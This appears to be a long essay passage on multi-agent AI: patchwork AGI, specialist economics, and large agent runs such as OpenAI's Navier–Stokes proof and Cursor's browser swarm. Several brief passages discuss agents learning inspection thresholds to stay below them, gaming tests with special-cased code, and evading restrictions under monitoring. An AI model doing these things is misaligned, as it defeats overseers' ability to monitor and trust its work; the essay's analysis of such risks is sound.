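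Kaplan has money at stake in how people judge the idea. iQ Company gives away its basic designs but, according to its *Consulting* page, charges selected organisations for advice. It also has the ten patent applications pending. In the 2025 essay, Kaplan disclosed that his largest stock holding was Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI.

Kaplan appeals openly to profit because he thinks companies will ignore any safety plan that costs them money or slows them down. He promises in the white paper that whoever builds the network first could gain a lead of two or three years, and might extend it until they dominate the market. He does not explain how a network with a single dominant owner would remain open and democratic.

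## Google DeepMind's hypothesis: general intelligence assembled from many agents

Drexler and Kaplan each described a system that somebody might decide to build. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), five researchers at Google DeepMind, consider how general intelligence could arise without anyone deciding to build it. In their scenario, companies connect many limited agents for ordinary commercial reasons, and the agents start passing work to each other. At some point the network can do all the tasks that people routinely do, although no single agent can do them all. They call this scenario, known as patchwork AGI, highly plausible but give no date or probability for it.

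Google DeepMind's researchers worry that most safety methods assume a developer can test the whole system before release. In a patchwork of agents, each developer could test its own agent, correctly find that it falls well short of AGI, and release it.

### A financial report by four agents

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends, and A combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

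As a made-up example, suppose the report takes three steps, and each specialist gets its own step right 90% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. If the orchestrator forwards the whole request to one specialist, that agent gets all three steps right about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3), the same as if it were working alone. If the orchestrator splits the job so that each specialist does its own step, the team succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9³). Sending each whole task to the best agent lets a network do anything that at least one of its members can do, and splitting tasks also lets it do things that are beyond any single member.

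The example is weaker than it looks, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. A single agent can have a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code, and many general agents now do. Single agents have also improved. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that took a person three hours. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

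Other differences between agents may last longer. Developers surround a model with software that guides it through one kind of work, often at the expense of other kinds. Models also have different strengths. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, a paper from May 2026, points out that no single model leads on every benchmark, and argues that a system of agents with different biases could cover more of what people do.

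A patchwork may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired a chemist to run one experiment but set all the goals itself. They accept that too much human help would make the idea trivial, since a company of people can already do everything that people do.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of narrow artificial experts should count as generally intelligent, because human intelligence also consists mostly of brittle expertise in particular fields. Some would reject this conclusion, but it seems right for tasks that fall within some expert's field. However, people can also learn a profession that did not exist when they were at school, and a patchwork could match this only if it had some way to produce new experts, as Drexler's development services did.

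### Would companies buy the specialists?

The economic argument is that most jobs don't need the most capable models. Suppose a company processes a million invoices a year. A top model costs 10 cents per invoice and gets 1% wrong, while a specialized model costs 1 cent and gets 2% wrong. The top model costs $90,000 more and avoids 10,000 errors, or $9 per error avoided. If a clerk can fix an error for $5, the specialized model costs less overall. Tomašev and colleagues think that most tasks are like this, so demand will produce many cheap agents, along with software that sends each job to the right one.

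Falling prices weaken the argument. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. If both prices in the example fall tenfold, the specialist is still ten times cheaper, but using the top model now costs only 90 cents per error avoided, so the company should switch to it. Tomašev and colleagues expected that specialists might stay slightly cheaper even then. That small saving may not cover the cost of choosing, checking and updating hundreds of specialists.

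Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, make a more ambitious case for specialists. They think today's large models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where rigorous abstractions already exist. For other fields, they would first build such abstractions, for example maps of how facts relate to one another, and use them to generate training material for small specialist models. A small general model would split a question about a new drug, for example, between a biochemistry specialist and a legal one. The system would use much less energy because only the relevant specialists would run, and its owner could replace one specialist without retraining the rest.

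This is a research programme more than a finished system. It also faces part of the problem that stalled symbolic AI, because somebody has to write down the structure of each field. The problem is milder here because the structure only has to produce good lessons for a neural network, which can learn some of what the lessons leave out.

Even if specialists dominate the market, they would not necessarily form a general intelligence together. A million agents that process invoices can still only process invoices. For the hypothesis to hold, specialists with very different skills must also find one another and work together.

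### Shared protocols and a better orchestrator

This is why Tomašev and colleagues pay so much attention to communication protocols. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to sources of data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents exchange messages and tasks. If 100 agents each need the same 100 tools, engineers might have to write 10,000 connections. With a common standard they write 200, one for each agent and one for each tool. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such standards may matter as much for general intelligence as improvements in the agents themselves.

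The Google DeepMind researchers expect the timing to depend on how hard it is for companies to put agents to work. After adopting electricity and computers, firms spent years reorganising before their productivity rose, and at first it even appeared to fall. Agent networks might likewise stay sparse for a long time. But if standards make it almost effortless to add an agent, the networks could become dense faster than anyone builds safety systems for them.

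A better orchestrator could also cause a sudden jump in capability. In the financial report calculation, success rises from 8% to 73% when the orchestrator learns to split the job, even though the specialists stay the same. Someone might install such an orchestrator deliberately, or an automated process might introduce it. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could work without an orchestrator if agents can look up each other's skills and buy what they lack.

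The size of the jump is limited, because an orchestrator can only combine what the agents can do. If none of them can perform a necessary step, and nobody can break that step into easier ones, the network will fail. A sudden jump is therefore most likely where agents have many skills that nobody has yet combined.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) make a related argument about the economy in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* They think tests of a single AI miss the thresholds of coordination at which agents begin to change markets, wages and organisations.

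### Why nobody might notice

A single AGI would probably have a release date and test results, but a patchwork may have neither, because its parts belong to many owners who each see only a small piece of the network. General ability might also build up so gradually that it has no clear arrival date.

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. The breadth matters because even the financial team, with its first report, solves a problem that none of its members could solve alone. They would track the hardest tasks that the best groups can complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce a new kind of ability. They would also watch the pattern of messages for "intelligence cores", which are clusters of agents that stay together and exchange a lot of information.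 A sudden improvement in problem-solving would be especially worrying in a group that was also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

Each of these signs is hard to read. To show that no member could solve a problem alone, somebody has to test every member, giving each one as much computing power as the group had. The membership keeps changing as owners delete, copy and restart agents, and as agents create their own helpers. A stable cluster with heavy traffic might be an emerging general intelligence, or it might be an accounting agent and the three agents that send it receipts. If agents can learn which level of activity triggers an inspection, they may stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the measurements secret.

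The biggest obstacle to monitoring is that somebody has to see the whole network. Google DeepMind's proposed monitoring and safeguards both depend on agents trading inside a controlled market whose operators record every transaction. But the company's researchers are most concerned about a patchwork of agents that forms spontaneously, and agents that different companies connect over the open internet might never enter such a market.

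It is also unclear who would be responsible for what the network does. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika also think that AGI may come from societies of agents. They hold that performance does not depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a mixed group fills a role. In *Agent networks* (2026), the governance adviser Mark Neely agrees about the quality of the work but not about accountability, and wants a named person to be accountable for the whole system. A company can appoint such a person for its own agents, but in a patchwork that spans fifty companies, each of the fifty people appointed would be accountable only for their own company's part.

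### From general intelligence to superintelligence

Tomašev and colleagues start with agents that fall short of AGI, whereas Genewein and colleagues, in a study published in June 2026 and since revised, ask whether large groups of agents that have already reached AGI could become superintelligent. Better coordination between agents is one of the four paths they describe, and they expect progress on any path to speed up the others. For instance, a new algorithm that halves the computing power needed to run a model also doubles the number of agents a data centre can hold. Only the path of larger models has a record long enough to extrapolate from. Genewein's November essay, *What comes after AGI?* (2026), again includes coordination among the four paths.

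The route through groups of agents matters most if single models level off at about human ability while computing power keeps growing. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI systems in operation could grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn a million into 625 million in two years. They think such a population might form organisations that outperform any human one, even if no single system were a genius. They leave open whether these organisations would do so across most of research and development or only on a narrow set of tasks.

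It probably depends on why the models levelled off. One possibility they discuss is that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones. They doubt that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. They suggest that a collective might be superintelligent despite this barrier. It might be superintelligent in speed and in the amount of work it could handle, but a million copies of the pre-Newtonian model would all lack the same concepts, and it is hard to see how communicating with each other would supply them.

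### A central planner or a market

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to organise the group. In a centralised group, a leading agent gathers information, makes plans and directs the rest. Human organisations need layers of managers because people communicate slowly. If each manager can supervise seven people, a firm needs six layers below the chief executive to reach 100,000 employees. An AI chief executive might communicate with every worker directly, so fewer messages would get lost or distorted.

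The layers of management in a human firm can stop a disastrous order, though, because any manager along the way may refuse to pass it on. An AI chief executive could send the same order to 100,000 agents at once, and if they were copies of the chief executive, they would be unlikely to see what was wrong with it.

The alternative is a market, in which agents buy and sell work and prices direct them to where they are most useful. An agent that is good at reading X-rays can respond to a higher price for readings without knowing why demand has risen. This lets the market solve problems that no participant understands, but it also means the market could start doing something harmful without any participant noticing. Genewein and colleagues expect the best form of organisation to vary with the situation.

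In both cases, the operators could expand their workforce much faster than an employer of people could. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, which now takes about 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the 1970s. People need years of training to do this work. If AI systems could do it, an operator could run 20 times as many of them within hours by postponing other jobs, or within weeks by installing more computers. Each could read several books in seconds and keep far more in its working memory than a person can. But they would still have to wait for experiments, and building a chip factory would still take a long time, however many researchers were available.

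A larger group of agents also needs more computing power, energy and coordination. Genewein and colleagues warn that adding agents may therefore quickly lead to diminishing returns.

### When specialisation pays for growth

Specialisation might overcome those diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which agents divide the work, each becomes more efficient at its part, and the group uses the saved resources to add more agents. A larger group can support narrower specialists than a smaller one, and these save more resources in turn. Human societies grew more capable in a similar way. Einstein, for example, was able to work out general relativity because he did not have to spend his days farming.

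The loop can produce rapid growth or level off, depending on whether later rounds of specialisation save as much as earlier ones. Suppose the first round cuts the cost of a group's work by 20%. The group can then do 25% more work on the same budget, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. If every later round also saves 20%, the group does more than nine times its original work after ten rounds. If each round saves only half as much as the one before (20%, then 10%, then 5%), its output never rises more than about 54% above the original level. Nobody has yet measured how these savings change from round to round for AI agents.

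There is also reason to doubt that the loop has begun. Genewein and colleagues admit that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often "superficial". Usually someone has just given a general model different instructions, or general agents have divided up the work themselves, so the gains often come from working in parallel. Ten agents that each read a tenth of the filings will finish sooner than one, but that doesn't enable them to do anything new.

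People specialise because nobody has time to train as both a surgeon and a tax lawyer. A general model has already learned from the textbooks of both professions, and each copy has that knowledge without further training. The main reason people divide labour therefore applies much less to AI.

It does not disappear completely. A developer could train one copy on far more simulated operations than a surgeon performs in a career, then run thousands of duplicates when hospitals need them. Copies with the same training can also come to know different things by working on different parts of a problem. How much they can gain this way is still unknown. Yang and colleagues' results with identical agents suggest the gain may be small, but those results came from small models on short problems.

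### The case for one general model

If the members of a team are copies, one agent may be able to replace them. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for this when the agents run on the same base model and take turns. A single agent can play each role in order, following the planner's instructions, then the checker's, with the same information each agent would have had. Since the model receives the same input at each step, the single agent is exactly as likely as the team to produce any given sequence of outputs.

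The single agent can also use less computation. Five separate agents reading the same 10,000-word filing process 50,000 words in total, while a single agent can process the filing once and reuse the result. The single agent never needs more computation than the team, and it needs the same amount only when the roles have no reading in common. The argument doesn't cover teams that mix different base models, and a single agent that plays the roles one after another is slower than a team working in parallel.

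Teams also use computing resources to communicate. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) defines the coordination cost of a task as the total length of the agents' messages plus a fixed overhead for every round. If agents exchange ten 300-word messages, one per round, and the overhead is equivalent to 50 words per round, the coordination cost is 3,500 words.

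Messages can also lose information. In the financial report example, a general model that gets each of the three steps right 90% of the time succeeds 73% of the time by itself, the same as the team of specialists. If each of the team's two handovers also has a 5% chance of being garbled, the team's success rate falls to about 66%. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tested agents on mazes, found that naively splitting a problem between current models can reduce their performance, and concluded that developers need to train models specifically to collaborate.

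Better models may need less help from a team. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent plans and the other carries out the plan. The pair did modestly better with weaker models, but its advantage shrank as the models improved. At least in this kind of team, the second agent seems mainly to make up for what the first cannot yet do.

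A single model can also learn what a team of agents has worked out. *AgentArk* (2026) trains a single agent on a group's reasoning, so that smaller models can approximate that reasoning without running the group. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) combines several roles inside one model by adjusting its internal activity, so that a single answer draws on all of them without messages between agents. If such methods keep improving, a specialist agent may keep its advantage only until the next general model learns its skill.

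The group is still useful, because in *AgentArk* it has to do the reasoning before one model can learn it. Teams could stay slightly ahead of single models, with each new model learning from the last generation of teams and then joining better ones. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent research, describes developers moving from instructions and fixed procedures to reinforcement learning, which builds teamwork skills into the model itself. A model trained this way might need other agents less often, but would also work better with them.

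Some divisions between agents will remain no matter how capable a single model becomes. *The Collaboration Gap* gives the example of agents with different access rights. A hospital's agent can read patient records that a drug company's agent cannot, and neither can see the accounts open to a bank's agent. One model could run all three agents and have every skill they need, but it would still have to act through separate agents, each with access to information the others lack.

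## The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem

Most of the teams described so far had a handful of members or were hypothetical. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a group of about 10,000 agents had found in less than four days. The proof settled a question about the motion of fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to liquids and gases. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The main equation is

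∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction), and f any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that nothing can compress the fluid.

Viscosity tends to smooth out a fluid's motion. Mathematicians wanted to know whether it always does, or whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. A solver can prove any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, a fluid can blow up under some smooth outside force. Because only C and D allow a force, all four could in principle have been true.

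The agents proved C and D in OpenAI's 165-page paper *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, which constructs a vortex that spirals inwards while it stretches into a thin column. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks slightly more slowly, and the fluid's speed grows slightly faster than τ^(−1/2). When τ falls to a ten-thousandth of its earlier value, the column is about 100 times narrower and the fluid in it about 100 times faster. Each unit of volume then has about 10,000 times as much kinetic energy, but the column's volume is about a million times smaller, so its total energy falls to about a hundredth. The speed can therefore grow without limit while the energy stays finite, as the problem requires.

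The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Any flow that blows up will satisfy the equation if f is defined as the result of putting that flow into the left side, but f then usually becomes infinite too. For the vortex, this happens where it meets the calmer fluid around it. The proof adds small ripples that draw energy from the swirling flow and carry momentum in the pattern needed to cancel the infinite part of the force, so the force that remains is smooth.

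Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had already produced blowups in related equations by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, though the forces they needed were not smooth. Scientific American notes that the prize problem as written is solved, but that some experts had imagined a harder version without an outside force.

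### From the first prompt to the proof

On August 28 OpenAI began training a new model, which soon surpassed its earlier ones in mathematics. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the researchers responded by setting agents to work on every open Millennium problem, a few other important problems and some easier ones.

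The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers divided them into groups whose members could communicate with each other. Some groups worked on statements A and B, trying to prove that fluids stay smooth, while others worked on C and D, trying to make a fluid blow up. Assigning sides was a simple way to get variety from copies, which might all have chosen the same wrong side if they had been free to choose.

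The first success came on one of the "easier" problems, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can blow up even without an outside force. This surprised the researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to build on. When a further-trained version of the model became available during the run, they switched the agents to it.

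The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and wrote new prompts that drew on them. TechSpot reported that Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this to a bumblebee carrying pollen between the groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of help.

It finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. An older model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

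### What the numbers mean

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. That is an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The true figure must be lower, because many agents joined only after the Euler result. The averages are also rough, because the totals may include groups that worked on the problem without solving it.

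For every message they sent, the agents produced about 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. If a typical message was 500 tokens long, messages made up about 1% of what the agents wrote. The agents therefore did most of the work by reasoning separately, and occasionally reported to one another. OpenAI has not said how much the agents read, which could be far more than they wrote in messages, because a single message may go to many recipients.

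In *Noam Brown* (2026), a podcast interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a person would need 4,000 years of full-time thinking to get through 130 billion tokens. This conveys the scale of the work but exaggerates the achievement, since many of those tokens went into dead ends and repeated work. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is at least a few hundred dollars per agent.

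The Euler proof took at most 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the upper limit for Navier–Stokes. Viscosity makes blowup much harder to achieve, so this difference doesn't show that the larger group was wasteful. But the smaller group also solved a famous problem, and the larger group had that solution to work from, so a fair count of the agent-hours behind the Navier–Stokes result would include the Euler run.

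### What people decided

The agents worked with little supervision, but people made several of the decisions that mattered most.

| Stage | What people decided | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Which problems to attempt, and which groups received which statements | Looked for proofs and exchanged results within their groups |
| After the Euler proof | To concentrate on Navier–Stokes, move agents there and give them the Euler proof | Had found the Euler proof, which the researchers did not expect |
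| Midway | To switch to a newer model and share ideas between groups | Codex condensed each group's most useful ideas |
| End | To publish the proof | Found the proof and translated it into Lean |

OpenAI's researchers were in effect the top-level orchestrator, making only a few decisions in four days while the agents handled everything in between. Moving agents to Navier–Stokes may have been the most valuable of these decisions. An orchestrating agent might have made the same choice, but this run does not show that it would have.

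OpenAI does not describe how the agents divided the work within a group. The researcher Noam Brown told Patel in an interview that agents can develop a division of labour, check one another's work and form hierarchies without being told to, according to *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, 许's Chinese account of the interview. It would be useful to know how far the 10,000 agents did this, because we would learn more about groups from a proof by self-organised teams than from one that a single agent found while the others searched elsewhere.

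The source of the ideas is also disputed. The rumour concerned the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had proved related results and put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts and says he got no answer. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI denies having seen their work, and that it at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the use of its products had helped its models, but later said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have had any influence.

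### How much did the group add?

The proof is beyond what any earlier AI system had achieved, but OpenAI changed two things at once. It used a new model much stronger than its predecessors, and it ran thousands of copies together. It reported no comparison with a single agent that had the same total computing power. It also did not report a run of 10,000 agents on an older model, which would have shown how much the new model contributed.

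According to 许, Brown gives the model nearly all the credit and the multi-agent system less than 10%. He also said that nobody at OpenAI had tried the problem with one agent. Brown has no obvious reason to play down multi-agent systems, since they are his field of research. But credit is hard to divide this way when both parts may have been necessary. A weaker model might have failed with any number of agents, and a single agent running the strong model might have been too slow.

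Brown said that on some benchmarks four agents get an answer in half the time that one would need, using twice as much computation in total. If the same held for every further fourfold increase, speed would grow with the square root of the number of agents, so 10,000 agents would be 100 times faster than one and use 100 times as much computation. By this very rough estimate, a single agent would need about 8,800 hours, or a year, to find the proof.

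Nobody knows whether the pattern extends that far. Brown told Patel there is little good science on groups of this size, and the experiments are too expensive to repeat many times. An agent working alone for a year might get stuck on a bad idea, with no other group to supply a better one. It might also do better than the estimate, because it would have all its earlier work in one place. Either way, its owner would probably stop it before the year ended and start again with a newer model, so the group may have helped mainly by letting OpenAI get the answer while the model was still new.

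The run also provides little evidence about teams of specialists, because all the agents that searched for the proof used the same general model, apart from the change of version. They differed in the statements they received, the approaches they tried and what they had discovered. Drexler, Kaplan and the Google DeepMind researchers all expected useful differences between agents to come largely from training or ability. In this run, copies of one very capable model were enough to find the proof, although OpenAI used another model to translate it into Lean.

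In November 2026 Alpöge and Buckmaster solved the harder version of the problem, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes their method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer finds an approximate solution whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Many researchers had expected this approach to work. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu also proved blowup for the Euler equations without a force, as OpenAI's 100 agents had done.

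Alpöge and Buckmaster relied heavily on AI, and Tao's account doesn't include the number of agents, so we cannot treat their work as the missing single-agent experiment. They also had two more months of AI progress to draw on. But the two mathematicians chose the strategy and worked with AI to carry it out, and they got a stronger result than the 10,000 agents had. A huge group of agents that people rarely interrupt is evidently not the only way to solve such a problem.

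### Why it mattered that a computer could check the proof

A large group produces many wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a correct proof, and a 1 in 20 chance of writing a wrong one that looks convincing. On average the group produces 10 correct proofs and 500 convincing wrong ones. Somebody who picks one of these at random will get a correct proof about 2% of the time. With a perfect checker, the group fails only if no agent finds a correct proof. If the attempts are independent, that happens less than once in 20,000 runs.

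Because copies share blind spots, the real chance of failure would be higher, and a vote or a checker running on the same model might miss a common mistake. Lean would still reject it, because it applies fixed rules that don't depend on the agents' intuitions. Lean can't supply the missing idea, but it can keep a group of agents from accepting a wrong proof because they agree on it.

Lean seems to have been used mainly to check the finished proof. The agents wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the full translation into Lean came afterwards. During the 88 hours, they would have had to judge for themselves which ideas were sound. A small error in a shared result could have misled thousands of agents for a day, and the final check would have exposed it only after the money was spent.

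Such checks used to be impractical for a proof of this length. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) points out that writing a proof in a form that a machine could verify was extremely tedious until very recently. OpenAI published the Lean version together with the readable one, so anyone can run the check without trusting the company, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observes. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, but that is a much smaller job than reading 165 pages of difficult mathematics, and mistakes in it are easier to find.

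The Lean check also leaves out most of what happened during the run. It shows that the theorem is true without anyone having to read the 2.7 million messages, which would take a full-time reader more than two and a half years at ten seconds each. But it could not show whether some agents had tried to get around their restrictions, wasted computing power or misled each other. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, a safeguard that had to work separately from the mathematics.

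A correct proof also doesn't have to be enlightening. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were saying that the solution had not taught them much (Brumfiel, 2026, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*). Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is a more extreme case. An internal AI model produced it only in Lean, and Tao calls it enormous and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it proceeds.

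### Results that are harder to check

Later that September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that scientists gave the agents only high-level direction.

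The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, so one agent might have done it in a little over two years. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single agent spotted the telltale repeats in the DNA by eye. The other agents mattered because nobody knew in advance which part of the databases to look at. Having many agents clearly helped, but the search required much less cooperation than building a long proof.

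Other scientists can confirm that the repeats exist by looking at the same DNA, but they need laboratory experiments to find out what the enzymes do, and by early October nobody knew. More agents could suggest a thousand possible functions in an afternoon, but testing them would still take laboratory time, so in a field like this a larger group may only add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

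It is harder still to check that a discovery is new. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, objected that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The earlier work was not in any public database, so searching one could not have settled the matter.

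Software falls somewhere between mathematics and biology. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had hundreds of agents spend a week building a web browser without human help. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) describes a team of "planners", "workers" and "judges" that coordinated across millions of lines of code. All the agents ran on GPT-5.2, so the judges probably shared many of the workers' blind spots.

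Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the browser "kind of works". It was buggy and incomplete, and one of the company's engineers admitted that he would not yet replace Chrome with it. Even so, the result was impressive for a model that is now old, on a project that might have taken human programmers months.

A computer can test much of a browser automatically by opening thousands of web pages and comparing each one with the correct display. Agents can use every failed test to improve the program, which makes the work well suited to a large team. But passing the tests does not prove that the browser is safe, because an attacker will look for a page that nobody thought to test. The agents could also reach a high score by writing special code for the test pages. To rule that out, Cursor would need tests that the agents had never seen and someone to read a good deal of the code.

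## Measurements of what additional agents add

OpenAI did not try the Navier–Stokes problem with a single agent, so nobody can tell from that run how much the other 9,999 contributed. Smaller experiments are better suited to this question because researchers can give one agent and a team the same task and budget, and repeat the comparison many times.

The results can look contradictory because extra agents can help in different ways. They may finish a job sooner, raise the chance that at least one agent gets it right, or solve a problem that one agent would never have solved. Each gain is calculated differently and has a different limit.

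### Finishing sooner

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program can run on several processors. mempko's *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a blog post, applies the result to AI agents. Some steps of a job have to happen one after another, and extra helpers do nothing to shorten them. If s is the sequential share of the work, and n agents divide the rest evenly between them, the job goes faster by a factor of

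1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

When a tenth of the work is sequential, ten agents finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and 100 agents about 9.2 times as fast. With 10,000 agents the speedup is 9.99, and no number of agents can raise it above 10. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 would cut the time taken by only about 8%. A faster base model also shortens the sequential part, which adding agents does not. If every agent ran ten times as fast, the maximum speedup over one of the original agents would rise from 10 to 100.

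Most projects don't split neatly into a sequential part and a parallel part. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) treats a task as a web of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. In Chai's simulations, a coordinator puts a new agent on a ready step whenever an existing agent runs out of steps it can start. The longest chain of dependent steps then limits the speed. If a project has 100 one-hour steps and the longest chain contains 20 of them, a team needs at least 20 hours, so it can be at most five times as fast as one agent. A sixth agent would have little to do for much of the time.

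Chai rates each run by the share of steps it finishes and by the value of the best step it reaches. Which rating matters depends on the job. A team inspecting a bridge has to check every bolt, while a team looking for a better way to train a model needs only one excellent result.

### Succeeding more often

If one attempt succeeds with probability p and n agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, the chance is about 10% for 100 agents, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. The formula assumes that there is a way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, as Lean can for a mathematical proof.

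Adding copies also doesn't help when p, the chance that a single copy solves a problem, is zero. If p is zero for half the problems in a collection, the success rate can't exceed one half, however many copies there are. Experimenters can't easily tell such problems from very hard ones, because 1,000 agents will almost certainly also fail to solve a problem with p = one in a million.

A real collection contains problems of varying difficulty. For example, it might have 100 problems in five groups of 20. A single attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of solving a problem in the easiest group, a 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 chance in the next three, and no chance in the hardest. If the attempts are independent, the averages are as follows.

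| Number of agents | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 73 |
| 100,000 or more | 80 |

At first, each tenfold increase in agents solves about 20 more problems, and then the gains stop. An experimenter who could run only 100 agents would see steady progress and no sign that it would end. With a different mix of difficulties, the same experimenter might see the gains fade after ten agents and miss a large group of problems that 10,000 agents could solve. Copies also share weaknesses, so the gains will usually be smaller than the formula predicts.

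### Solving what was out of reach

Agents that exchange partial results can do much better than agents that work separately. Suppose a proof needs three smaller results, or lemmas, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any one of them. An agent that must find all three alone succeeds one time in a billion. With 10,000 such agents, the chance that any of them succeeds is 1 in 100,000. If the agents instead post each lemma when they find it, and the others can recognise it as correct, the group will almost certainly find all three.

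However, one agent could do the same with enough time. If it makes 10,000 attempts at each lemma and keeps whatever works, it has the same chance as the group. So if the agents are copies, an apparent gain in ability may be a gain in speed. A group would still have an advantage beyond speed if its members had different information, the work was too large for one agent to keep track of, or a single agent tended to get stuck on its first idea.

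A single agent, however, remembers everything it has done, while a team loses information when its agents message each other. Only experiments can show which advantage is larger for a given kind of work.

### One agent against teams of up to four

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing a single agent against teams of up to four. (This is a different Kim from the one who studied correlated errors.) They ran 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

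The teams were organised in four ways. The members of an independent team never communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the reports. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the members talk to each other directly. Each team had the same tools, instructions and total number of reasoning turns as the single agent, so each member had fewer turns.

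| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
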